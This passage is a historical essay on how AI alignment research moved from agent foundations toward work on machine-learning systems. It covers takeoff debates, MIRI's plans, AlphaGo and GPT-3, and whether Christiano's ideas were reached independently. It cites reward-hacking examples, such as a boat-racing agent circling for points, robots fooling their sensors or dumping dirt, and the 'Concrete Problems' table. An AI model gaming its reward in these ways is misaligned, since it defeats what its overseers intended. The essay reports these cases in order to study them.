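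Not everyone thought this settled the matter. In a forum thread, *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, one contributor distinguished the ability to learn from what someone can do after learning. A caveman may have been able to learn nearly as well as a modern engineer, but the engineer, with an education and a world full of tools, can do vastly more. If AI is similar, a small improvement in learning ability could still bring a sudden jump in what a system can do. The thread began because fourteen months had passed without a thorough rebuttal of Christiano, and MIRI said it had not had time to write one. Many readers must have formed their opinions after seeing one side argued at length and the other only in short comments.

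Christiano was never certain that takeoff would be slow. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance after debating it with Yudkowsky. In a later comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised this to 40–50%, although his probability for the most abrupt scenarios had fallen below 10%.

These changes are compatible because Christiano's economic test can classify very similar futures differently. Suppose human output stays at one unit a year, and AI adds output that triples every year. The world economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one unit to three, taking the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI was producing only 1/81 of a unit, so the total had already grown from about one unit to two. With a little ordinary growth, this counts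 as a four-year doubling, and the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling comes first and the takeoff is fast. Christiano thought that AI output was already more than tripling each year, but he expected several things to slow the takeoff, including that people and AI can produce more together than separately.

World output has not yet doubled at either speed, so nobody can judge the forecast by its own test. Ordinary growth is not evidence against Yudkowsky either, because he expected it to continue until AI suddenly killed everyone. The part of the argument that mattered most for research has held up better, since useful but flawed systems arrived well before anything superintelligent, and researchers have been able to study their failures. Ngo, otherwise very critical of Christiano, considers him vindicated in predicting a much slower takeoff than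 Yudkowsky originally did.

### What researchers say changed their minds

Ngo thinks the main intellectual arguments that changed the alignment community's outlook came from Christiano's public writings. Ngo saw some of this change himself, since he joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. But he concentrates on Christiano partly because Christiano wrote so much down, and histories that rely on written sources tend to give too much credit to the people who wrote the most. Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, was one of the main people to develop the new approach but published little about his views. Ngo's impression is that the researcher Carl Shulman also had similar ideas but set them out in public only much later.

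In 2018, Rohin Shah was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment research. He told Perry (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, that he had changed his mind and now expected progress in AI to be continuous, and that posts by Christiano and AI Impacts had convinced him. If superintelligent AI was going to cause a catastrophe, he expected smaller disasters first, and before those some minor failures with the same underlying cause. He thought one could trace such failures back to existing systems, and gave the example of an OpenAI program for a boat-racing game, which had learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race.

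Shah kept this view and went on to an influential job. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), gradual takeoff comes first on his list of considerations, because it would let people correct AI systems along the way. Wiblin introduces him in an interview as the head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. According to *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a forum post about his views, he still believes that current trends point to a more continuous takeoff.

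Shah explained his other changes of mind differently. He had come to think that the problems of today's narrow systems have much the same causes as those of superintelligent ones. When Perry asked why, he said he had thought about the problems a lot. His own research had made him less hopeful about working out people's goals from their behaviour. If someone picks an apple over an orange, an observer can't tell from the choice alone whether they like apples or like oranges and always choose badly. He had also concluded that there would be no definite moment when the first AGI appeared, but could not remember whether he had read this or thought of it himself.

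The posts changed what Shah expected from AI and made him more confident that research on current systems would still be useful later. They did not convert him from agent foundations, because he had worked on programming languages before he worked on alignment.

Some readers of *Arguments about fast takeoff* described its effect on them when they nominated it for a collection of the forum's best posts. One had moved strongly towards expecting a continuous takeoff, but "from a position of ignorance". Another thought the arguments had significantly shifted many people's opinions. Two gave much of the credit to a graph someone else had drawn in the comments. People nominate posts they admire, so their comments are a poor guide to how the average reader reacted. At least one reader, who already knew Christiano's position and had expected a post with so much work behind it to be more convincing,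 came away less inclined to believe in a continuous takeoff.

Other testimony has little to do with Christiano's arguments. Ngo says he joined OpenAI in large part because he was attracted to prestige and power. He now distrusts the reasons that people in the field give for their choices, because anyone who wants an exciting job at an AI company can easily find an argument that it will make AI safer. This is a serious problem for the persuasion explanation, because a researcher who took a job for the salary or the status might sincerely remember Christiano's essay as the reason.

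Anthropic's first paper, published in 2021 and quoted by Ngo, gives a reason that fits the circumstance explanation. It says that researchers used to have an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because there were no highly capable general-purpose AIs to study, and that large language models had changed this. Christiano had reasoned similarly in a 2016 essay, but he thought the excuse had already gone. If researchers were bound to draw this conclusion once large language models existed, his arguments may have brought the work forward by about five years for the people they persuaded. But the paper is not independent evidence, because Amodei and others at Anthropic had worked alongside Christiano at OpenAI.

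The dates also limit what the testimony can explain. Its clearest examples concern takeoff, and Christiano published his case on that in 2018, about two years after AI companies started hiring safety researchers. The 2016 essay came early enough to have influenced more of the field, but neither Shah nor the readers who nominated the later post said the essay had made them give up agent foundations. Still, Christiano's arguments could have persuaded people in conversation well before he published them. Shah told Perry that ideas usually reached his newsletter three to six months after he first heard of them, and that some of MIRI's might never reach it.

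It is reasonable to believe someone like Shah, who can name the posts that changed his mind and say what they changed it about. But he might well have come to expect gradual progress anyway from watching language models improve over the next few years.

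## What deep learning's results changed in researchers' expectations

A new AI system can change what alignment researchers work on even if nobody makes a new argument, because it changes what they expect. A researcher who comes to expect AGI in ten years will hesitate to start on a theory that needs twenty, and one who comes to expect AGI to be a large neural network has more reason to study how neural networks go wrong. The two expectations are connected because the sooner AGI arrives, the less time there is to invent a different way of building it. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that MIRI's staff had come to think AGI might arrive sooner, which altered their view of what research would be useful in time and made them think AGI was more likely to resemble present-day machine learning.

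### Images, video games and Go

AlexNet won the 2012 image-recognition contest. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3, Gwern writes that a graduate student trained the network on two graphics cards, in a computer that cost perhaps $1,500. Gwern estimates that in 2010 everyone who genuinely believed in deep learning would have fitted into a moderately sized conference room. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, recalled that the ideas already existed, but researchers lacked data, computing power and the conviction that large networks would work if they had both. AlexNet gave them a reason for that conviction, but a network that labels pictures does not pursue a goal, so people who worried about powerful agents could learn only a limited amount from it.

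DeepMind's Atari agents did pursue goals. Between 2013 and 2015 the company trained networks to play dozens of old video games, using the same learning algorithm for each game and giving it only the screen's pixels and the score. MIRI's theorists could admire this and still think it didn't address their hardest problems, because a video game has a built-in score. Of the versions of his diamond example, Soares considered the one with a tamper-proof score solved in principle. He published that essay a few months after DeepMind reported its results on the full set of games.

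AlphaGo was harder to dismiss. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that the program had beaten the European Go champion 5–0, and in March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Go has far too many possible continuations for a program to search them all. AlphaGo used one network to pick out promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and searched only the lines of play that the networks rated highly. It learned from about 29 million positions in human games and then from games against itself.

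Readers of LessWrong, a forum used by many people interested in alignment, immediately disagreed about what this meant. In *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016), one argued that people could have drawn equally bold conclusions when computers first beat professionals at checkers or chess. In Go, both players see the whole board and nothing happens by chance, whereas people cope with hidden information and can learn from a single example. Another replied that the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for most other thinking, so a method that had mastered both images and Go might soon master everything. A third thought the result was no stronger a sign that AI was imminent than the image-recognition results of 2012.

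These readers wrote before anyone knew what would come next, so the thread is more useful than most later recollections, even though they were not a representative sample. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky points out that the early signs of flight and nuclear energy look obvious only in hindsight, and that newspapers from the time show people were unsure whether they were signs at all.

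Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was a big deal, though he found it hard to interpret. During the match with Lee, he wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) about how AlphaGo's games looked evenly matched to human experts until it won them. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game in a way that he acknowledged at least partly invalidated what he had written.

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, shifted Yudkowsky's expectations further. It used one network instead of two, trained without human games, and surpassed every earlier version after playing against itself for days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) treated this as evidence in an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to advance through the slow accumulation of specialised knowledge and components from many companies, but AlphaGo Zero had become stronger without using centuries of human knowledge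 about Go. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted the original AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He concluded that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own view was.

AlphaGo Zero made neural networks look more like a route to AGI. It also made Yudkowsky more confident that progress could be very fast, a view Christiano disputed. Yudkowsky noted that AlphaGo Zero's training resembled a method of Christiano's called capability amplification. The network chooses better moves when it can search ahead, and training then teaches it to pick those moves without searching.

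The comments on *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* contain a smaller example of a belief surviving a striking result. One reader doubted that a similar program could match conventional chess programs on equal hardware, and suspected that the best size for a neural network in chess was zero. Less than two months later, DeepMind trained such a program for a day, and it beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program. The reader then estimated that DeepMind's program had used about 5,000 times as much processing power, or about twelve doublings. By a rough rule, each doubling of speed would add 20 points to Stockfish's rating, for a total of about 240. A player with that advantage scores about 80%, slightly better than DeepMind's program had managed. The result was therefore still just about consistent with the best size being zero. This reply was reasonable, since the original prediction had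 specified equal hardware, but it also allowed the reader to learn almost nothing from the defeat.

### MIRI in 2016 and 2017

MIRI is the best test of whether deep learning's results could change researchers' plans without persuasion, because its senior researchers knew the case for prosaic alignment and mostly rejected it. In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo's match with Lee, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch began spending most of their time on machine learning. They made up half of the research team and planned to continue for at least a year. But MIRI called the work an "initial inquiry" into what would follow if techniques like the existing ones produced AGI, and in its overall agenda it remained agnostic about whether they would. MIRI cited several years of progress in deep learning and did not mention AlphaGo.

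The new programme kept many of the old questions. One of its eight problems was how to make a system pursue the goal of having a strawberry in the room. Training can reward the system only for what its sensors report, so it could get the reward by fooling them. This is close to Soares's diamond problem, but for a machine that learns from data. Another problem was how to use a hundred examples to teach a system to make burritos, without it producing something that only technically counts, such as a minuscule burrito.

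MIRI also had a motive that did not depend on what AGI would look like. In its August 2016 strategy update, MIRI said that it chose the programme partly because it could draw in machine-learning researchers, who would find it easier to collaborate on this than on logical uncertainty. Half of the team moved to the programme, but that does not show how far MIRI's beliefs had changed, because MIRI could have wanted these researchers' help even if it expected AGI to come from something other than machine learning. The motive still supports the circumstance explanation, because deep learning's success made these researchers so numerous and worth recruiting.

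The 2017 update is better evidence about beliefs. MIRI gave four examples of why its senior staff now expected AGI sooner. Three were about people and money: AI was attracting more talent and funding, leading laboratories had made AGI their stated goal, and groups associated with AGI were becoming profitable. The fourth was AlphaGo, which impressed the staff because existing techniques had met so few obstacles when scaled up to a task as hard as professional Go. MIRI did not consider it a conceptual advance, but the result led the staff to lower their estimate of how many breakthroughs it would take to match humans at other tasks.

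This brought MIRI closer to Christiano's premise that AGI might need no fundamentally new idea, though none of the four reasons was one of his arguments. The change was modest. Staff thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier, but they still put a medium-to-high probability on its taking longer. MIRI also said the list was far from complete and that it had already been moving in this direction for various reasons.

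MIRI's research did not follow its expectations very closely. Soares scored progress in each area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Most of the machine-learning work fell under error tolerance and value specification.

| Area | Predicted for 2016 | Achieved in 2016 | Predicted for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and modelling a world one is part of | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
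| Trusting a smarter successor | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In 2016 both areas fell short of his predictions, while every part of agent foundations in the table met or exceeded his predictions for it. The scores are one person's judgement of a programme that was months old, and the low predictions for 2017 partly reflect how many hours MIRI planned to spend on each area. Even so, a MIRI researcher who wanted to make progress had little reason to leave theory.

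By July 2017 Taylor and LaVictoire had left, and MIRI (2017) reported that its priorities had "shifted somewhat" with their departure and the arrival of four new researchers. In a fundraising post later that year, MIRI (2017) mentioned a workshop on Christiano's agenda and placed most of the machine-learning programme under "robust delegation", the problem of safely handing a task to another agent. MIRI thus lost two of the three people who had begun its work on systems like current ones in the same year that its staff came to think AGI was more likely to resemble them. The circumstance explanation accounts well for what MIRI believed but less well for what it did, which also depended on who worked there and which problems they were making progress on.

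### Language models and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI presented GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Both learned by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection from the internet. GPT-2 could write convincing passages. GPT-3 was mostly just a bigger model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), 117 times as many as GPT-2. After seeing a few examples in its input, it could translate, do some arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and solve verbal analogies with no further training.

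This was the most striking evidence so far for the *scaling hypothesis*. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a suitable network design, they can get increasingly intelligent behaviour just by training larger networks on more data with more computing power. This is more specific than the claim that AGI will be prosaic, since known methods might have led to AGI only after much clever engineering.

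Gwern explains why predicting text should lead to intelligence by following a model's error during training, measured in bits per character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. A model that learns how often each letter occurs gets down to about 5, and one that learns to spell gets to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. People's error is roughly 0.7. Getting from 2 to 0.7 requires abilities that are difficult to learn and rarely needed, such as remembering ten sentences later that a character has died, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer will not melt. A model that always uses the right pronoun for a woman, instead of picking "he" or "she" at random, reduces its average error by less than 0.02 bits. To keep improving, a model eventually has to learn things that look like reasoning and knowledge of the world.

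Gwern had found this argument logically sound but never convincing, because a real model might need more text than exists, or stop improving long before it learned anything subtle. GPT-3 eased these worries. Its error lay on a curve that researchers had fitted to much smaller models, about 2.57 × *C*^−0.048, where *C* is the amount of computation and one unit is a day at a quadrillion operations per second. GPT-3 used 3,640 units, which gives an error of 1.73, on a different scale from the one above. A thousand times as much computation would give 1.24. Each tenfold increase removes only about a tenth of the error, but the curve showed no sign of flattening.

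The curve predicted a model's error but not its abilities. Gwern asked what a model with an error of 1.24 could do, and knew of nobody who could answer. Two people could therefore accept the same graph and disagree about whether the trend led to AGI.

GPT-3 changed some minds. Gwern had been highly sceptical of arguments for scale in 2004 and had expected the gains from it to run out at about GPT-3's size, but now conceded that its proponents had been right. Three months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2020) reported in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* that learning from unlabelled data, which GPT-3 relied on, had improved far faster than expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, reread Yudkowsky's essay on AlphaGo Zero and thought that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a simple, standard design with enormous computing power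 had again beaten more specialised systems.

### Systems to experiment on

Besides affecting forecasts, language models offered alignment researchers a system that people could talk to. In 2016, when MIRI described the system that writes original stories, nobody could build a good one. Early experiments with human feedback taught simple behaviours in toy environments, where a person could judge whether the system had done what they wanted but could not ask it about anything. In 2019 Dario Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss human values with it and give it feedback, according to her book, which *What just happened?* quotes. His colleague Geoffrey Irving recalled that they had struggled to make their models follow instructions and had then decided to make the models stronger.

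Researchers could find language models useful to study without believing that they would become AGI. They could use one to study how people might supervise a system whose answers they cannot fully check, and they would learn something whether AGI came in five years or fifty. Soares and Fallenstein had accepted in 2014 that part of alignment research would have to wait for an actual system, and language models were a candidate. But some people at MIRI doubted that experiments could ever justify trust in a superintelligence, and they had no reason to change their minds.

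Amodei pushed for larger models partly on the grounds that alignment research needed them. Some of the results that changed the field's direction therefore came from alignment researchers who already thought they should be studying machine learning, so those results were not purely a matter of circumstance.

### DeepMind and the early language models

DeepMind had the staff and computers to build a large language model early, and some of its researchers explicitly aimed to build AGI. But Ngo, who joined in 2018, recalls in *What just happened?* that the company as a whole paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2. Its most senior people, especially chief executive Demis Hassabis and researcher David Silver, had firm views about which algorithms would lead to progress, and the GPT models looked more like feats of engineering. The few people there who thought seriously about AGI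 mostly believed that an intelligent system would need some kind of body, even if only a simulated one. One team was building a large virtual world called Gaia, in which agents were meant to develop intelligence as animals had, by hunting and eating one another.

In 2019 Jan Leike, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in a talk to his team that AGI might be about six years away, for reasons similar to the scaling hypothesis. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody else at the company was sympathetic, except its co-founder Shane Legg. This is one person's memory of one company, and it doesn't show what people elsewhere believed. Gwern, observing from outside in 2020, formed a similar impression. As Gwern understood it, DeepMind expected to build AGI from parts modelled on those of the brain, and each part would have to be invented before it could be scaled. Five months after GPT-3, no other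 organisation had presented a model of the same type even a tenth as large.

According to Sebastian Mallaby's history *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind was the deciding factor. Hassabis thought language had limited value to a system with no experience of the world it describes. Irving replied that the people who wrote the text had that experience, and that their writing contained their knowledge. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

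Irving's argument succeeded where a published result had failed, but he also knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. Although he couldn't tell his colleagues about these models, he could say with some authority that DeepMind was falling behind. If he had stayed at OpenAI, GPT-3 would probably have convinced DeepMind of this within a year or so. His argument therefore brought the change forward by much less than the three and a half years between Christiano's essay on prosaic AGI and GPT-3.

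New results kept giving sceptics less reason to doubt that neural networks could lead to AGI, so arguments mostly affected how early a person changed their mind. A delay of three years could still matter a great deal, because AI companies were forming their first safety teams between 2016 and 2019, and anyone who waited for GPT-3 would have missed that period. But many people would not have waited that long, since MIRI's staff had already partly changed their views because of AlphaGo.

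Even after much stronger results, researchers could still disagree about how soon AGI would arrive. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an alignment researcher admits to being strongly influenced by whoever they last talked to. The researcher's median estimate for superintelligence is decades away after talking to some colleagues and less than ten years away after talking to others. OpenAI's model o1 also shortened these estimates, but the researcher had seen the same systems before each conversation. Ngo notes that even Leike and Amodei, who foresaw the power of scaling better than almost anyone, expected AGI to have arrived by now.

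People who entered the field later had less to change their minds about. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a follow-up from May 2022, Gwern suggests that anyone who came to deep learning in 2017 or later will never appreciate how much it has changed. A student who began alignment research in 2021 did not need Christiano's essay or a surprise like AlphaGo to take neural networks seriously. But the student still had to decide whether experiments on existing models could help make a far more capable one safe, and a system's performance at Go or at predicting text helps very little with that decision.

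## Whether others arrived at the same programme on their own

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Google and DeepMind began work similar to Christiano's. If he had little influence on them, this supports the circumstance explanation. Sociologists and historians of science have long treated independent discoveries of the same thing as evidence that the discovery was bound to happen, and have argued about how good the evidence is.

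### Multiple discovery and contingency

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, which both Newton and Leibniz invented. The sociologist Robert Merton built on this in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton suspected that most discoveries made by one person would have been made by others too if the first announcement had not led them to stop. He still thought great scientists were important. Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and it took about 30 other scientists to make the same ones.

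Multiples can be common even when no particular discovery is inevitable. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 184 apples will have two hands on them and 61 will have three, which is roughly the ratio in Merton's figures. But 368 will have no hand on them. If one picker had stayed at home, there is a 37% chance that nobody else would have reached for that person's apple.

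Similar discoveries are also easy to mistake for the same discovery. Thomas Kuhn's *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959) looks at twelve scientists who grasped some part of energy conservation between 1830 and 1850. Kuhn found that no two of them had really said the same thing. Their findings look like one discovery because later physicists knew how the parts fitted together.

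A later debate concerned whether science had to reach the results it did. Andrew Pickering argued in *Constructing Quarks* (1984) that physicists could have developed an equally successful physics without quarks. Ian Hacking, in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), contrasted this claim with the view that any successful investigation of the same subject would reach equivalent results. Even on that view, people have to ask the same questions to get the same answers, and the questions may depend on accidents of history. A research agenda like alignment's consists mostly of questions and proposed methods, and it has no correct version that every competent group must eventually find. Some of its questions are hard to avoid, though, because anyone who trains enough game-playing programs will eventually see one collect points in a way its designers didn't want.

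### Russell's group at Berkeley

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, recognised the problem independently of Christiano. In 1998 he had proposed inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from someone's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. In 2014 he gave a warning much like MIRI's about mistaken objectives and systems that acquire resources. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI quoted this warning in their 2016 machine-learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Russell was also the lead author of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, which came out in January 2015 with an open letter that some 8,600 people had signed by mid-2016.

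His group's main early contribution was *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, which appeared in June 2016, five months before Christiano's essay on prosaic AGI. They took their motive from Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. They gave the example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt, and so keeps dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. They expected a solution to help with self-driving cars and personal assistants as well as with the long-term future of AI.

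Their proposal is a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. In one example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that the human prefers staples, but not by how much, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by teaching the robot, giving up 0.02 on the first two items and gaining 4.1 on the robot's.

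Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning misses this because it assumes that people behave as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot finding its way around a grid, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that simply earned the most reward.

The paper cites neither Christiano nor MIRI, and its acknowledgements list only funders. This makes it the best evidence that someone else could have reached alignment research through academic AI. But the group's work differed considerably from prosaic alignment. The theory contains little about neural networks, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", an ambition at least as close to MIRI's as to Christiano's. Two years later, *An Efficient, Generalized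 Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presented a faster way to solve such games, tested on a cooking task, and conceded that the method was still far from handling real-world problems.

The group was also exposed to the ideas of people who worried about superintelligence. Its paper cites Bostrom's book, the 2010 edition of Russell's textbook had already discussed Yudkowsky's ideas about friendly AI, and Christiano was at the same university. Russell's case is therefore good evidence about what would have happened without Christiano's essays, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had argued that advanced AI was dangerous.

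### Steinhardt and "Concrete Problems"

Jacob Steinhardt came earlier and closer to Christiano's programme. In June 2015, as a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford, he published *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, an essay meant to encourage other AI researchers to set out their own views on the risks. The first half is about ordinary engineering. Steinhardt complained that machine-learning models were opaque and fragile, and that nobody could predict when they would work. One program for finding names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset but 58% accurate on another that looked much the same.

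In the second half, Steinhardt argues that highly capable AI needs extra precautions. His most interesting reason is that an AI can learn facts more easily than values. It may notice a false belief when its predictions turn out wrong, but it may never encounter anything that corrects its values. He recommended research on learning values, learning from unreliable human examples, making AI reasoning transparent and formally specifying what a system should do.

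Steinhardt probably reached these conclusions partly on his own. His publications include a 2011 paper on verifying the behaviour of control systems subject to random disturbances, so he was interested in reliability early on. But according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, he and Christiano were among the five founders of a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers in 2012. In the essay, Steinhardt cites three of Christiano's posts and thanks him for comments on a draft. He relies on the machine-learning literature in the half on ordinary engineering, and refers to Christiano, Bostrom and Yudkowsky when discussing the longer-term problems. The engineering half would probably have been much the same if he had never met Christiano.

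A year later, both men were among the six authors of Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper illustrates five problems with a robot that cleans offices:

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone because asking people about every object would take too long |
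| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use methods from a factory floor that are dangerous in an office |

Amodei and colleagues chose not to base their case on superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation. They also thought accidents would become more important as AI systems gained autonomy and learned by acting in complicated environments. Olah, who announced their paper in a post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, similarly wanted to ground the concerns in real machine-learning research. Christiano's argument was about what AGI might look like, whereas even a researcher who thought AGI was centuries away could have shared this motive.

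"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not show whether its other authors would have arrived at the same programme without Christiano. The two lead authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, were at Google Brain, but Christiano was a co-author, and the paper names his and Steinhardt's informal writings as an inspiration for parts of it.

Christiano's likely influence differs across the five problems. Amodei and colleagues found a sizable earlier literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, and some of them had seen distributional shift while training speech-recognition systems. Research on both would almost certainly have grown without Christiano. There was less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, though researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI had written about both. Scalable oversight, the problem of training a system when people can check only a little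 of what it does, is closest to what Christiano was writing about at the time. The paper might well have existed without him, but with less attention to this problem.

Later agendas do not help much in testing whether others arrived at the programme on their own. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave a new list of problems in response to large models, and Christiano was not an author. But two of its four authors, Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also co-written the 2016 paper.

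### DeepMind and reward modelling

By November 2018, DeepMind had its own agenda, set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). The paper started from the problem that tasks such as running a business or answering emails do not come with a score, as games do. Leike and colleagues proposed learning a score from people's feedback on what a system does. A second model learns to predict that feedback, and the system trains on the predictions. This should work if people's intentions can be learned and judging a result is usually easier than producing it.

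Sometimes even judging a system's work is too hard. For example, a person training a system to write fantasy novels would have to read every novel. Leike and colleagues suggested using human feedback to train simpler assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The person could then judge the novels with the assistants' help, and the novel-writing system might in turn help to judge something harder. It was an open question whether the assistants' small mistakes would grow from one stage to the next.

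The first part of this programme had clear origins outside the alignment field. Leike and colleagues cite a 2009 method by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone for training agents on human ratings, and 2012 work by two other groups on learning from people's preferences between sequences of behaviour. Deep learning made it possible to apply such ideas to harder tasks, and somebody would probably have done so even without Leike and Christiano, who did it together in the 2017 paper on human preferences.

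The recursive part is much harder to separate from Christiano's work. Leike and colleagues call it an instance of his *iterated amplification*, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of an AI to answer. A new AI then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of it to tackle harder questions. The DeepMind paper also takes an argument about why recursion might reach very difficult tasks from a 2018 paper on AI debate by Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Amodei. Its acknowledgements list Christiano first among the people who gave detailed feedback.

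Even iterated amplification partly resembles work done elsewhere. AlphaGo Zero's training followed much the same cycle, as Yudkowsky noticed, and Thomas Anthony and colleagues separately published a similar method in 2017. But these researchers wanted stronger players and could use the rules of the game to determine who had won, while Christiano wanted to keep human judgement in charge of systems that people could no longer check unaided. As with the work of Kuhn's twelve scientists, the ideas do overlap, but they are not the same discovery.

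### How independent the cases were

| Work | Date | Contact with Christiano | Contact with MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's essay | June 2015 | Co-founder of a summer programme; cites and thanks him | Cites its 2014 agenda; thanks Soares and his predecessor as director, Luke Muehlhauser |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | June 2016 | None in references or acknowledgements | None in references or acknowledgements |
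| Amodei and colleagues | June 2016 | Co-author | Cites several papers; thanks Jessica Taylor |
| Leike and colleagues | November 2018 | Earlier co-author of Leike's; cites and thanks him | Cites both its agendas |

The more closely a programme resembled Christiano's, the more contact its authors had with him, as one would expect if he influenced them. However, people also seek out colleagues who already agree with them, and an acknowledgement shows who read a draft but not who supplied the ideas. The one entry in the table that shows no contact with him is also weak evidence of independence, since Amodei and colleagues thank Dylan Hadfield-Menell for helpful discussions in a paper from the same month.

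Leike's history shows that contact went in several directions. The DeepMind paper lists some of his earlier work as progress on MIRI's agenda, so he knew agent foundations first-hand. By 2018 he and his co-authors regarded answers to MIRI's questions mainly as a source of intuitions for practical work. He is one of the few clear examples of conversion, but he had also worked with Christiano and spent years at a company devoted to deep learning, so either persuasion or circumstance could explain the change.

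If ten possible machine-learning programmes each had an independent 20% chance of appearing, the chance of at least one appearing would be 89%. If all ten depended on the same few conversations, that chance could be as low as 20%. The real situation was somewhere in between. Robustness and safe exploration had their own literature, Russell had his own route to value alignment, and methods for learning from human feedback were several years old. Some kind of safety research on machine-learning systems therefore looks very likely even if Christiano, then a doctoral student, had chosen another subject.

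By the same arithmetic, at least one programme is almost certain to appear in the first case, but any particular one probably won't, so this is little evidence about what the programme would have contained. Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all came from papers that Christiano co-wrote or commented on, and Russell's group, which had the least contact with him, produced nothing similar. Merton would object that others had no reason to reinvent an idea once Christiano had published it, so the lack of independent versions is only weak evidence that nobody else would have found these ideas. Still, without him the field might have done a good deal of work on robustness and simple human feedback, and much less on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

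Even if others were likely to take the same direction, they might not have done so soon. Suppose there was a 90% chance that someone else would have started a comparable programme within ten years, with the same chance in each year. There would then have been a 63% chance that nobody started one within two years, and the median wait would have been about three years. A delay that long would have lasted through most of the years in which AI companies formed their first safety teams.

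## How funding, jobs and recruitment sorted researchers

A field can change direction even if nobody in it changes their mind. If only some kinds of work lead to grants and jobs, people doing the other kinds gradually leave, and those who stay train the next generation. Someone who only counts papers could easily and wrongly conclude that researchers had been persuaded.

### Wentworth's selection model

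In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, who prefers theoretical approaches, compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two newcomers to the field, Alice and Bob, who are new computer science graduates with a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when the sensors people rely on are misleading. Bob chooses debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a person judge a question too hard to judge unaided.

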